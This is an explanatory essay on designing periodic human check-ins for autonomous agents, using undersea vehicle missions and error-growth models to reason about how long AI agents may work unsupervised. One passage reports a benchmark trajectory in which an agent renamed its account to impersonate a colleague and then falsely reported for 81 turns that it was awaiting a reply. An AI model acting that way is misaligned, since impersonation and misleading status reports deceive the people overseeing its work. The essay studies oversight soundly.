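# Periodic Check-ins as a Model of Human Oversight for Autonomous Agents

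## How people supervise vehicles they cannot reach

A periodic check-in is a planned contact at which a person reviews what a machine has done since the last contact and may correct it, redirect it or stop it. Between check-ins the machine works alone. Operators of undersea vehicles have little choice but to use this arrangement, because a vehicle at depth is out of radio contact. It works for hours, days or weeks, then surfaces, reports and receives new orders. Its operators have to decide in advance how long it may go without human contact and what it may do in that time. They also have to account for the chance that it goes wrong before anyone can check on it. People who leave AI systems to work unattended now face the same decisions with far less experience.

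### Why a submerged vehicle is out of reach

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity well. According to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*, it completely absorbs a signal in the common Wi-Fi band within about ten centimetres. GPS fails underwater too, because it depends on radio signals from satellites. A submerged vehicle therefore has no radio link and has to estimate its position from its speed, its heading and the time elapsed. The estimate generally gets worse the longer the vehicle stays down.

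Remotely operated vehicles work on a cable that carries power and a fast data link, so an operator on the ship can steer them directly. The cable limits their range, and the ship has to stay in the area. In deep water the cable itself becomes a burden. The towed system that searchers used for flight MH370 in the southern Indian Ocean needed 8,000 metres of it. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) have no cable and therefore lack that fast link.

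That leaves sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Acoustic modems can send data over tens of kilometres, but Hydro International gives a typical rate of only a few hundred bits per second at such distances. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a study of remote manipulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that a coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would take about two seconds to send over an acoustic link of 30,000 bits per second. At 300 bits per second, the same picture would take more than three minutes.

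The link also has long delays and tends to drop out. A signal takes about four seconds to reach a vehicle 6,000 metres down, and the reply takes another four. Echoes from the seabed and the surface interfere with the signal, and variations in the speed of sound create shadow zones that it does not reach. An operator can expect to receive the vehicle's position, its status and perhaps a note that the sonar has detected something. The link cannot carry a live sonar map beyond about 100 metres. The vehicle stores its survey data on board, and people see the data only after they recover the vehicle.

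An acoustic link also needs a receiver within range, usually a ship, and keeping a ship at sea for weeks is expensive. The only practical way for a vehicle far from any ship to reach people is to surface and call by satellite.

### Supervisory control

This way of working is usually called supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits and intervenes from time to time while a machine runs the task. Brooks and Sheridan recount that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed it in 1967 to get around the time delays that make equipment in deep space hard to control. An operator who moves a distant arm by hand has to see the result of one movement before making the next, so a delay holds up every step. In experiments on space manipulation, delays made tasks take at least four times as long.

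Ferrell and Sheridan modeled their method on the relation between a human supervisor and a subordinate. The operator plans the work, instructs the remote computer, monitors its performance and corrects it where necessary, but leaves the detailed movements to the computer. One coded instruction stands for a long series of movements, and the computer sends back only the information needed for effective supervision, so both orders and reports can be short. Short messages make the method suitable for a low-bandwidth acoustic link, but they also mean that the supervisor judges the work largely from a summary produced by the machine under supervision.

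*Superman*, named after the system it describes, shows the method on a small scale. In one example program, a mechanical arm takes a nut off a bolt. It grips the nut, turns it half a turn and pulls. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm releases it, goes back and turns again. Once the force falls below the limit, the nut is free and the computer returns control to the operator. The operator doesn't need to watch each turn, but can take over at any point using a stop button and the control stick.

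Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control could improve performance even when the operator had a clear view and no delay. It outperformed every form of manual control they tried except an arm that let the operator feel the forces at the far end. Their tasks were short laboratory jobs such as fetching tools and opening valves, so the result does not carry over to a machine that works alone for a day. It does suggest that supervisory control is more than a way to cope with bad communications.

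The best-known vocabulary in the field, a scale of ten levels of automation, comes from the same MIT laboratory. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed the scale and reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, their sensors and their manipulators. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's senses and hands to a distant place. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

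In the form that later writers usually reprint, the scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting entirely on its own. Levels five and six bear directly on check-ins because they differ in what happens when the supervisor is absent. At level five, the computer carries out an action only if a person approves it, so the work stops until someone responds. At level six, the computer allows the person a limited time to object and goes ahead if no objection comes.

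Some critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though O'Reilly notes that the original report never set out to give any. Others objected that a single ladder makes more automation look like less human control. In the US Navy's Advanced Unmanned Search System (AUSS), for example, the vehicle does all of the steering, but people still make the decisions on which the search depends. AUSS is an untethered vehicle for finding objects on the seabed at depths down to 20,000 feet. *Supervisory Control of Untethered Undersea Systems* (Uhrich and Walton, 1995) explains that joystick control of such a vehicle is impossible, because a constant stream of commands through the water would drown out the replies and leave the pilot without feedback. AUSS therefore navigates by itself and runs its own search pattern while it sends compressed sonar images to a ship. When an image looks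 promising, the operators order the vehicle to break off and take photographs. If the object is worthless, a single command sends the vehicle back to where it left the search.

Uhrich and Walton compare this with a search by a vehicle that has no communication link. A simple vehicle would record sonar data over the whole area and come home. People would study the data and send the vehicle out again to photograph every candidate, even if the first was the object they had lost. A smarter vehicle might photograph candidates on the first trip, but its designers would want it to be cautious, so it would often pass over the right object and go on searching. Uhrich and Walton were arguing for a system they had helped develop, and they offer reasoning here rather than measured results, but the reasoning is sound. A long gap between contacts is a disadvantage even when nothing breaks, because information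 that would have changed the orders arrives after the vehicle has carried them out.

The ten levels don't account for that drawback. Each level describes how a person and a computer divide a decision, without specifying how much time passes before anyone looks at the result.

### The four parts of a check-in arrangement

Someone who sets up check-ins must choose four things. The interval is the time, or number of steps, between check-ins. The standing permissions are what the agent (here, the vehicle) may do between check-ins without asking. The contact window is the limited period in which a check-in can take place. The default on silence is what the agent does when a check-in passes without a human answer.

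All four appear in the ordinary working cycle of an undersea glider. A glider moves without a propeller by changing its buoyancy to sink and rise, while its wings turn that vertical movement into slow forward motion.

The glider dives with the orders from its last contact. These typically include a series of waypoints, a maximum depth, the sensors to run and the conditions under which it must abandon the dive. These orders are its standing permissions, and a change of destination that they do not cover has to wait for a person. The glider next reports when it surfaces, commonly a few hours later.

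Once its antenna is clear of the water, the glider takes a satellite position fix. The difference between the fix and its own estimate is the navigation error it built up during the dive. It then sends a report to shore by satellite with its position, battery state, any faults and a sample of its measurements. A pilot reads the report and may send new orders, such as a different course, a shallower depth limit or an instruction to stay at the surface for recovery. Unless told to stay up, the glider then dives again.

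The pilot has to fit this work into the contact window. While a glider is at the surface, it is not doing its job, it drifts with the wind and current, and a ship may hit it. Operators therefore keep the window short, often only minutes, which limits how closely anyone can examine the report.

Sometimes no orders come because the satellite call fails or nobody is at the desk. A glider commonly counts down at the surface and then dives again on the orders it already has. Brooks and Sheridan wanted a remote vehicle that loses its link to be able to take simple actions on its own, such as continuing the task, stopping, or returning to the surface. The right default depends on the surroundings and the state of the vehicle. Continuing makes sense for a healthy glider in open water, but a glider with a failing battery may be lost if it continues.

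A propeller-driven survey vehicle goes through the same cycle, but it moves faster and usually puts more equipment at risk. In either case the four parts depend on one another. Engineers in the 1970s specified that a machine under supervisory control should decide for itself only over short periods and under restricted conditions. An operator who lengthens the period will usually have to tighten the restrictions, improve the machine or accept a larger possible loss.

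### From a few hours to several weeks

The time between check-ins varies widely among undersea vehicles. A multi-week mission by HUGIN Endurance, an eight-ton AUV about 40 feet long, is at the long end. Its maker, Kongsberg, reports in *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission* that the vehicle received its last navigation update from a transponder ten hours into the dive, then ran without human interaction or outside navigation aids for the rest of the trip. The table compares that mission with three more common arrangements. One is surfacing daily, as the British long-range vehicle Autosub did in a five-week trial in 2022.

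| Arrangement | Interval | Freedom between check-ins | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea glider | A few hours | Steers towards set points within a depth limit | Frequent position fixes, low speed, preset conditions for ending a dive |
| Autosub, 2022 trial | About a day | Follows a planned route under water | A daily position fix and the chance to change the plan |
| Drifting float | About ten days | Sinks, drifts, rises and measures; cannot steer | Very few possible actions; a failure costs one instrument among many |
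| HUGIN Endurance, as Kongsberg reports | Several weeks, with no human contact after the early part of the dive | Navigates alone over a range of 1,200 nautical miles, at depths of 50 to 3,400 metres | Accurate navigation on board; no person can step in |

A machine may need less frequent supervision because it does less, so the interval column is not a ranking of ability. One example is the drifting float, which oceanographers use in large numbers to measure temperature and salinity. A float sinks to a set depth, drifts with the current, measures the water on its way up and sends the results by satellite. It can safely go ten days without contact because it does not steer or make decisions, and if it fails, its owners lose only one instrument and have a gap in their data. A glider is more capable, but its pilots hear from it many times as often because it has a destination and the current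 can push it off course.

HUGIN Endurance goes a long time between check-ins for a different reason. This large vehicle has to navigate a great distance on its own, so its owners depend on it navigating well and its equipment continuing to work. Ten days of silence would be routine for both the float and HUGIN, but HUGIN's owners would have far more at risk.

A short interval between check-ins does not prove that a machine is poor. Uhrich and Walton write that AUSS could navigate well enough for its operators to send it to a place miles away and go to lunch. The operators stayed in contact because the ship was there anyway and because people were better at recognising the object of the search. Uhrich and Walton concede that communication matters little where the mission is very simple or very little would be lost in a failure, and the float meets both conditions. Judging whether an interval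 is reasonable therefore requires knowing what the machine is free to do during it and what would be lost if it failed.

### Long-running AI agents

A long-running AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, mostly other software, to pursue a task for hours or days without a person approving each step. It may edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages. A developer might give an agent a large programming job in the evening and review the result the next morning. This review resembles a vehicle's surfacing because the developer was absent during the work, has limited time to look at it, and relies at least partly on a report that the agent wrote. The developer then has to compare the state of the work with the original request and let the agent continue, give it new instructions or stop it. As with a vehicle, people need to settle four things beforehand: how many hours or steps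 pass between reviews, what files, accounts and money the agent may use, how much time to set aside for the review, and whether the agent waits or continues if nobody answers. Unlike the operator of a submerged vehicle, the developer could check on the agent at any time, but human attention is scarce, and a person who had to approve each of several hundred steps would save little time by using an agent.

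## A five-week undersea mission with daily check-ins

On 10 May 2022, engineers from Britain's National Oceanography Centre towed a 3.6-metre autonomous underwater vehicle out of Plymouth and released it. It returned under its own power on 13 June, after travelling about 2,000 km to the edge of the continental shelf and back. No ship accompanied it from the first afternoon onward. Pilots in Southampton ran the mission by satellite and could reach the vehicle only when it surfaced, roughly every 12 to 24 hours.

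The vehicle was the first of the Autosub Long Range 1500 class, whose number is the depth in metres it can withstand. Phillips, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Autosub Long Range 1500*, list every significant set of orders, with the time the pilots sent it and the length of the leg. They built and operated the vehicle themselves, but they openly describe two failures that each lost the mission about two days. The National Oceanography Centre's short page on the same trial, *Distance Records Broken*, gives the distance, the depth and the daily surfacing but omits both failures.

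### Precautions before launch

Help would have been slow to arrive once the vehicle was far out. The boats the team had arranged for emergency recovery could work 25 to 60 nautical miles from a safe harbour. Recovery more than 60 nautical miles beyond the Isles of Scilly would have required a large ocean-going ship, so the team timed the trial to overlap with a research ship's work in the same waters. They also notified the Royal Navy, the coastguard and local fishing communities.

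The planners divided the route into legs, each ending with the vehicle surfacing. They chose surfacing points away from shipping lanes and from places where the vehicle might drift into one. They also avoided the main fishing grounds and left a margin for navigation error near the coast, where tidal currents are strong.

Before the trial, the vehicle had run continuously for ten days in Loch Ness, and its software had run for six weeks on a test bench connected to real hardware. The team also simulated the 43 most complex missions at four times real-time speed, and found and corrected some wrong time limits in the mission scripts.

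The vehicle had few backup components. *OCEANIDS*, a 2018 design paper by Furlong, Marlow and colleagues, explains that a sister vehicle for work under ice has two of every critical component. The long-range vehicle could not spare the energy for that, so it relies mainly on software. A health monitor compares depth, pitch, height above the seabed and other measurements with preset limits, and checks that the vehicle stays inside a permitted area. If something goes out of bounds, the vehicle can change its plan or abandon it. This works only when a measurement looks wrong. The boundary check is little help against a bad compass, because a submerged vehicle uses the compass to work out its position.

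The pilots worked through a web-based system described in *Oceanids C2* (Harris, Lorenzo-Lopez and colleagues, 2020). According to the paper, this kind of piloting needs skilled people on call day and night to make new plans and deal with surprises such as aborted dives and calibration drift. The 2022 trial had both aborted dives and a calibration problem.

### Longer legs in the first four days

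The mission began with very short runs. The table gives the first eight legs and the time before the pilots sent their next orders. It leaves out a stop of less than an hour on the first day, when the vehicle dived in place so scientists could compare its measurements with a ship's.

| Orders sent (UTC) | Leg | Distance (km) | Time to next orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May, 07:11 | Run on the surface | 0.5 | 35 minutes |
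| 10 May, 07:46 | Dive to calibrate the compass | 1.2 | 2 h 23 min |
| 10 May, 10:09 | Dive to check the alignment of the instruments | 1.4 | 53 minutes |
| 10 May, 11:02 | To a monitoring station off Plymouth | 7.4 | 3 h 30 min |
| 10 May, 15:15 | First leg without a ship | 35 | 15 hours |
| 11 May, 06:14 | West along the coast | 37.3 | 15 hours |
| 11 May, 21:38 | West along the coast | 77.5 | 33 hours |
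| 13 May, 06:39 | Past the Isles of Scilly | 90.6 | 38 hours |

Two staff on a nearby research boat piloted the opening runs and then handed control to Southampton. The first leg without a ship took the vehicle around the Eddystone rocks, and it surfaced within 350 metres of its target after 35 km, an error of about 1 per cent. On later coastal legs, the error was typically under 2 per cent of the distance. By the time the pilots sent the vehicle on a 90 km leg, they had several measured results to justify the distance.

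The team had laid out the route and its surfacing places before launch, and the first legs were short partly because of where they lay, so the legs did not grow longer simply because earlier ones had gone well. Phillips and colleagues say only that the early transit let the operators learn how the vehicle behaved near the shore. When the vehicle surfaced, the pilots could hold back the next leg if the last one had gone badly.

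"Daily" is also approximate. On the way home, the pilots ordered legs of 113.1 and 134.8 km, and each time about two days passed before they sent new orders. The vehicle may have surfaced in between without needing any, but some check-ins were probably closer to two days apart than one.

### How a recalibration sent the vehicle astray

The compass on this vehicle picks up small errors from its own sensors, and the crew corrects for them in the water. The vehicle swims a square with sides of 250 metres while it records the magnetic field. When plotted, the readings should form a ring, and the distance of the ring's centre from zero gives the error. The onboard software subtracts that error from every later reading.

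The vehicle had completed this calibration successfully off Plymouth. West of the Isles of Scilly, the pilots decided to repeat it before the scientific work began, because they expected the direction of the Earth's magnetic field to have changed by about one degree since the first calibration, and its horizontal strength by about 2 per cent. A heading error of one degree puts a vehicle roughly 1.5 km to the side after 90 km, so the potential gain from recalibrating was modest.

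The pilots sent the order at 20:58 on 14 May. The vehicle finished sooner than expected and surfaced. While the pilots were still considering why, they sent it on to the next waypoint, 25.1 km away. During that leg they found that the calibration had failed because they had not allowed the vehicle enough time to reach its waypoint. They tried again at the new location at 11:00 on 15 May, and the calibration appeared to succeed. At 12:50 they sent the vehicle 88.8 km south.

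When the vehicle surfaced from that leg, it was close to where it had started and about 90 km from where it should have been. The planners had chosen the surfacing places carefully, but that could protect the vehicle only if it reached them. By luck, it came up near a place they had already used.

The pilots sent their next orders at 20:04 on 17 May, 55 hours after ordering the long leg. Phillips and colleagues give no surfacing time, so the exact detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault to the moment a person learns of it, is unknown. A fault here means an abrupt failure after which the work is wrong until someone finds it. Counted from the start of the leg, the delay was at most 55 hours and probably not much less than 35 hours, the time the leg should have taken at the usual 0.7 metres per second. If the failed attempt on 14 May had already put bad values into the compass,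 the fault began about 16 hours earlier.

Once they had the position, the pilots immediately suspected the compass, and a 2 km test dive confirmed the fault. They rebooted the vehicle by satellite to restore the calibration from Plymouth, and a second 2 km dive showed that it was steering properly again. By 23:07, three hours after ordering the first test, they had sent it south once more. This time they split the journey into legs of 25, 25 and 38 km so that they could check its position along the way, and they sent new orders every 11 to 16 hours. The 34-day mission lost 58 hours to the fault, counting from the first time they sent the vehicle south to the second.

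The engineers found the underlying cause only after they recovered the vehicle. When a calibration failed, a bug in the onboard software applied poor values to the compass. Phillips and colleagues do not explain why the second attempt looked like a success.

The compass had been working well until the pilots tried to recalibrate it. Any change a supervisor makes at a check-in can introduce an error, and here an operator's mistake and a software bug combined to turn a small correction into a much larger error than the one it was meant to remove. Recalibrating was still reasonable given what the pilots knew, since the procedure was a standard part of every launch and had worked four days earlier. Their weaker decision was to command a long leg immediately afterwards, when one calibration attempt had failed and nobody had tested the result of the other.

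The pilots had a report that the calibration had succeeded, but it was wrong or at least misleading, because it showed only that the procedure had run to its end. A short dive followed by a satellite fix would have shown whether the compass now pointed the right way, because the fix does not depend on the compass. The 2 km tests on 17 May each took between one and two hours, including the time to send the next orders. A similar test on 15 May would very probably have revealed the fault two days earlier. This is easy to see in hindsight, and a pilot who tests after every change will spend many hours at sea confirming that nothing is wrong. But a test of an hour or two is worth doing before a leg that lasts a day and a half.

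The pilots were able to rescue the mission because they had a saved state, a stored earlier condition to which the work can be returned. (Programmers call this a checkpoint, which is easily confused with a check-in by a person.) The old calibration was still on board, and the pilots had good evidence that it worked, since the vehicle had used it to navigate for four days with small errors. They could go back to it without understanding what had gone wrong. If the bad values had overwritten the stored ones, a reboot would have changed nothing, and the pilots would have had to attempt a third calibration with the same faulty software. A saved state cannot recover lost time, however, and it would not have helped if the vehicle had hit something while off course.

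### The false altitude readings

The other failure began on 22 May, at the edge of the continental shelf. At 07:22 the pilots ordered a 46.2 km leg out over deeper water. The vehicle began to measure heights above the seabed that were far too small for the location. This set off a safety rule that makes it surface if it measures less than a minimum height for more than ten seconds, so that it does not hit the bottom. Its surfacing was a triggered contact, one that the agent or an automatic monitor starts because something has happened. It brought the pilots in early, and they sent new orders at 12:03, less than five hours after the leg began.

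The pilots tried two more dives from the same place, one to 50 metres and one to 250, and each time the rule brought the vehicle back up. They could tell that the readings were unrealistic but not what was producing them, because the vehicle sends only a subset of its data by satellite.

Meanwhile the vehicle was stuck on the surface, one of the riskier places for it. Waves could damage the mechanisms that move its rudder and stern planes. The pilots monitored the tracking signals that ships broadcast and saw no ships within 10 km. They then ordered the vehicle to travel along the surface to shallower water, where it dived normally on two test legs of 22 km each.

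From this they concluded that the vehicle could not dive directly in very deep water, so they changed the plan. They had it follow the seabed down the continental slope at a constant height to keep the bottom within range of its sonar. On 24 May, 49 hours after the failed leg began, it set off for the 650-metre contour. The next leg took it to 1,000 metres, so the trial met its depth goal, though not by the originally planned route.

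The engineers found the explanation after the vehicle was ashore and they had the full data. The sonar reliably detects the seabed only from within about 150 metres. Farther up, its processing can mistake echoes in the water for the seabed, especially where the water is full of life, and the trial coincided with the spring plankton bloom. The engineers have since improved how they filter the readings and decided to let operators block out echoes from the upper part of the water.

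The two failures caused delays of similar length for different reasons. The compass fault set off no alarm, so the vehicle carried on for at least a day before anyone noticed, though a single position fix then pointed the pilots to the cause. The pilots learned of the problem with the altitude readings within hours, but spent two days working around it because they could not explain it. More frequent contact would have shortened the first delay but hardly affected the second, which required better data.

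The data can be coarse. *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore-Launched AUV Surveys* (Bodenmann, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the summary that a sister vehicle sent after each mission in a North Sea survey in autumn 2022. The software divided the mission into 54 equal sections and fitted a few figures for each, including the average and lowest height above the seabed, into one satellite message of under two kilobytes. For a 12-hour dive, each section covers about 13 minutes, whereas the safety rule reacts to a ten-second event.

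On one dive in that survey, the vehicle surfaced early under the same rule. Again the pilots could see from the summary that it had been below its minimum height, but not why. This time the reading was correct. The vehicle had passed over a deep hollow in the seabed, where the terrain changed suddenly. The pilots made no more dives at that site and brought the vehicle home. In May they had tried again, with better reason, because the water was obviously deeper than the readings implied. But when the data cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real danger, pilots risk losing the survey if they stop and the vehicle if they continue.

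### What one trial can and cannot prove

Phillips and colleagues regard the trial as proof that a vehicle of this class can do useful scientific work far from any ship. The vehicle used about half of its energy, so they estimate that deployments of three to four months and 3,800 km are realistic if the instruments draw little power. They report that neither of the two major failures had shown up in earlier trials or desk-based work, and they conclude that vehicles need testing in the real world. They also say the trial exposed limits in the data sent ashore, which they intend to work on.

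Their case for real-world testing is strongest for the altitude readings. Loch Ness had allowed dives to only 220 metres, and none of the earlier trials had taken place in a plankton bloom. The compass failure is a weaker example because it resulted from the combination of a time limit that was too short and a bug in the handling of a failed calibration, neither of which depended on being at sea. Simulation had already revealed wrong time limits in other mission scripts, and a rehearsal on land with a forced calibration failure might have exposed the bug.

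A single voyage also provides little evidence about the fault rate, the expected number of faults per unit of time. If major faults occur independently at a constant rate, two in 34 days is statistically compatible with anything from one every five days to one every 140 days, a range far too wide for setting a schedule. That assumption is also doubtful, because the faults had particular causes and the engineers acted on what they learned.

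The trial also does not show that a day was the right interval, since the team did not try the same voyage with check-ins every six hours or every three days. The vehicle returned safely partly because both failures happened in open water. If the compass had failed on the first night, when the vehicle was finding its way around the Eddystone rocks, the vehicle might have been lost before the pilots could reboot it.

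The same vehicle has since made a longer voyage. The National Oceanography Centre (2024) identifies it as the one that travelled from Iceland to Scotland that summer. BBC News' *Down into the ocean's 'twilight zone' with Boaty McBoatface* reports that the journey lasted 55 days and covered more than 2,000 km, with engineers sending instructions by satellite around the clock. This makes it harder to dismiss the 2022 result as a fluke. But the BBC's report does not cover how often the vehicle surfaced or what went wrong on the way, so it is stronger evidence of the vehicle's reliability than of how often people need to check on it.

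## Estimating how far the agent can drift before the next check-in

The Autosub pilots could send the vehicle on a 90 km leg because they knew roughly how far off target it would surface. Anyone who sets a check-in interval needs a similar estimate of how wrong the work could be by the time a person next looks at it. Some of that error is drift, a gradual departure from the intended path, goal or standard, and the rest comes from faults. Both grow with t, the time since the last correction, but at very different rates.

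### Four ways error can grow

A steady bias that adds an error of b every hour produces a total error of bt after t hours. A vehicle with a slightly misaligned compass veers to the same side throughout a straight run, so traveling twice as far puts it twice as far off course. An AI agent that files one invoice in a hundred under the wrong heading also accumulates errors at a steady rate.

Random wandering consists of small errors that go either way and partly cancel. Its typical size after time t is σ√t, where σ is the typical error after one unit of time, so a run four times as long ends with about twice the error. Noise in a vehicle's speed readings causes this kind of error.

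A sudden fault either happens or doesn't, as when a rudder jams or an agent deletes the wrong folder. If faults occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). This formula doesn't estimate the damage, which can be any size.

Compounding error grows by a fixed proportion g per unit of time, so an error that starts at e₀ reaches e₀(1 + g)^t after t units of time. This happens when later work builds on earlier mistakes. If an agent bases a program's design on a wrong assumption, the components it writes next may depend on that assumption, and later components may depend on those.

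The table compares the four using invented rates. All three kinds of drift reach 25 metres after one hour, about 1 per cent of the distance an Autosub covers in that time.

| Time since last correction | Steady bias | Random wandering | Compounding error, 10% an hour | Chance of a fault, λ = 0.01 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m | 1% |
| 6 hours | 150 m | 61 m | 40 m | 6% |
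| 24 hours | 600 m | 122 m | 224 m | 21% |
| 72 hours | 1,800 m | 212 m | 21,700 m | 51% |

After six hours the compounding error is the smallest of the three. After three days it is twelve times the steady bias.

Suppose the operators can accept an error of 1 km. The steady bias and the compounding error both reach that limit after about 40 hours, while random wandering takes 1,600 hours, more than two months. Relaxing the limit to 2 km doubles the allowable interval for the bias and quadruples it for the wandering, but adds only about seven hours for the compounding error. Halving the initial error would have the same effect as doubling the limit. The size of the error at the first check-in is therefore a poor guide to when the next one should be, unless the operators also know how the error grows.

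Faults need a different kind of limit, because better steering doesn't make them rarer. The operators have to decide what chance of a fault between check-ins they can accept. If faults occur at a rate of 0.01 an hour, a limit of 10 per cent allows an interval of about ten and a half hours.

Operators need to compare errors after runs of different lengths to tell how the error grows. If doubling the run doubles the error, the agent probably has a bias. An increase by a factor of about 1.4 suggests random wandering, and a factor that keeps rising as runs get longer suggests compounding. Real errors mix these patterns. One large fault can also distort an average, so it makes sense to record faults separately.

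### Navigation error under water

The Autosub usually travels at 0.7 metres per second, which is about 60 km a day. An error of 1 per cent over that distance is 0.6 km, and the 2 per cent error its pilots saw on coastal legs would be 1.2 km.

Those figures apply when the vehicle can track the seabed. Nortek's *Navigation for long-range AUVs used in environmental monitoring* explains that a downward-facing sonar measures the vehicle's speed relative to the bottom, which the vehicle combines with its compass heading. On the leg past the Isles of Scilly, Phillips and colleagues recorded tidal currents of up to 0.35 metres per second, half the vehicle's own speed. Its speed over the ground varied between 0.35 and 1.05 metres per second, and it sometimes had to point 30 degrees away from its waypoint. It still stayed within about 50 metres of its planned track because the sonar detected the effect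 of the current.

In mid-water the seabed is out of range, and the vehicle can measure its speed only relative to the water around it. If that water moves, it carries the vehicle along without any onboard instrument detecting the drift. Phillips and colleagues warn that large errors can build up quickly here, though they give no percentage. A constant current of 0.1 metres per second would carry the vehicle 8.6 km in a day, about 14 times the 1 per cent allowance, although a reversing tide would undo part of that. The same vehicle may therefore need a much shorter interval between check-ins over deep water than near the coast, even if all its equipment works perfectly.

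At the other extreme, Kongsberg says HUGIN Endurance returned from its multi-week mission with a position error of about 0.02 per cent of the distance travelled. Over 1,200 nautical miles that is roughly 440 metres, whereas a 1 per cent error would have been 22 km. At the Autosub's speed, a 0.02 per cent error would be only 12 metres a day.

Some of the difference comes from HUGIN's better equipment. The much smaller Autosub uses low-power sensors, which save energy but are somewhat less accurate. But the HUGIN figure comes from its maker, covers one mission, and describes the error at the end. Phillips and colleagues point out that a misalignment between the compass and the speed sensor causes an error proportional to the vehicle's distance from its last position fix. On a trip out and back, this error grows on the way out and shrinks on the way home. A vehicle can therefore be much further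 off course at its farthest point than when it returns.

HUGIN may also have corrected its own position estimate. Kongsberg Maritime's datasheet *HUGIN Endurance AUV* lists terrain-referenced navigation, which matches the shape of the seabed to a stored map. Each good match limits the accumulated error much as a satellite fix would, without any human contact. Kongsberg announced that the vehicle used no external aids after the first ten hours, but didn't mention this technique. If the vehicle used it, an operator could learn little from the 0.02 per cent figure about how quickly error grows where there is no good map.

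None of these percentages allows for faults. The compass failure in the Autosub trial left the vehicle about 90 km from its target, roughly a hundred times the error that a 1 per cent allowance would predict for that leg. The trial had two major faults in 34 days, which suggests about a 6 per cent chance of one on any given day, though two faults are too few for a reliable rate. The check-in schedule should still account for faults as well as drift.

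### Reliability over many steps

If each step of an AI agent's work succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N steps succeed is p^N. At 99 per cent per step, fifty steps all succeed about 61 per cent of the time, so a supervisor who checks in after fifty steps has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and note that, at 99 per cent per step, the chance that every step succeeds falls below half at 69 steps.

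This is the fault formula with steps in place of hours and a fault rate of about 0.01 per step. Small improvements in reliability therefore allow a much longer interval between check-ins. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, the agent could take 500 steps with the same 61 per cent chance of finishing without a fault.

Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline. It assumes that every step is necessary, that the agent never repairs a mistake, and that an error doesn't affect the reliability of later steps. Agents often violate all of these assumptions, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula's estimate.

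Steps also differ greatly in importance. In a trajectory that Wang and colleagues take from a benchmark, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A count of steps would give the 81 idle turns far more weight than the two actions that caused the problem.

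### Time horizons and the constant fault rate

Researchers usually measure an agent's reliability on whole tasks. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it. METR, which tests AI models' capabilities, publishes time horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a simple assumption could explain such results on a set of research-engineering tasks, namely that the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. If the half-life is h, the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). It should therefore succeed a quarter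 of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon.

If the fault rate were constant, one published horizon would be enough to work out a check-in interval for any level of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks. A constant fault rate would put its 80 per cent horizon at 0.32 times that length, or about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

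The discrepancy is just as large when measured in failures. A constant rate predicts that the agent will fail about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks. METR estimates that it fails 20 per cent of them, more than three times as many.

Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis of a constant fault rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, which suggests that the fault rate falls as a task continues. If so, agents do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks longer than their 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

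Hamilton's analysis adds one parameter, κ, to the formula, so that the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^κ). A κ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower κ gives a falling one. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost to run, reports that Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. For Claude Opus 4.5, that range implies an 80 per cent horizon of between 44 and 82 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too long. A κ of about 0.48 would match both of METR's figures.

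The gap has several possible explanations, with different consequences for a supervisor. Some agents may misunderstand a task at the start, in which case those that get past that stage really are less likely to fail later. Agents may also notice and repair some of their mistakes, and a longer task gives them more chances to do so.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the fault rate on each task were constant. Suppose 40 per cent of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 20 hours. The agent would then succeed on about 80 per cent of tasks at 27 minutes and 51 per cent at 289 minutes, close to METR's two figures. The apparent fault rate falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the runs still on track are mostly easy tasks. If the agent were still on track after nine hours of a hard task, it would be as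 likely to go wrong in the next hour as it was in the first.

Some of the gap could also come from measurement. METR fits a smooth curve to results from tasks of many lengths and reads both horizons from it, rather than directly counting successes at each length, so the curve's shape affects the distance between them. A few short tasks with faulty scoring would also lower the 80 per cent horizon.

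Assuming a constant failure rate is too optimistic for the short intervals that careful supervisors are likely to use. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 could do about 44 minutes of work at 90 per cent reliability, but on METR's curve its reliability has already fallen to 80 per cent at 27 minutes. A published 80 per cent horizon, where one exists, is a better starting point than an extrapolation from the 50 per cent figure, and the agent's own record on similar work is better still.

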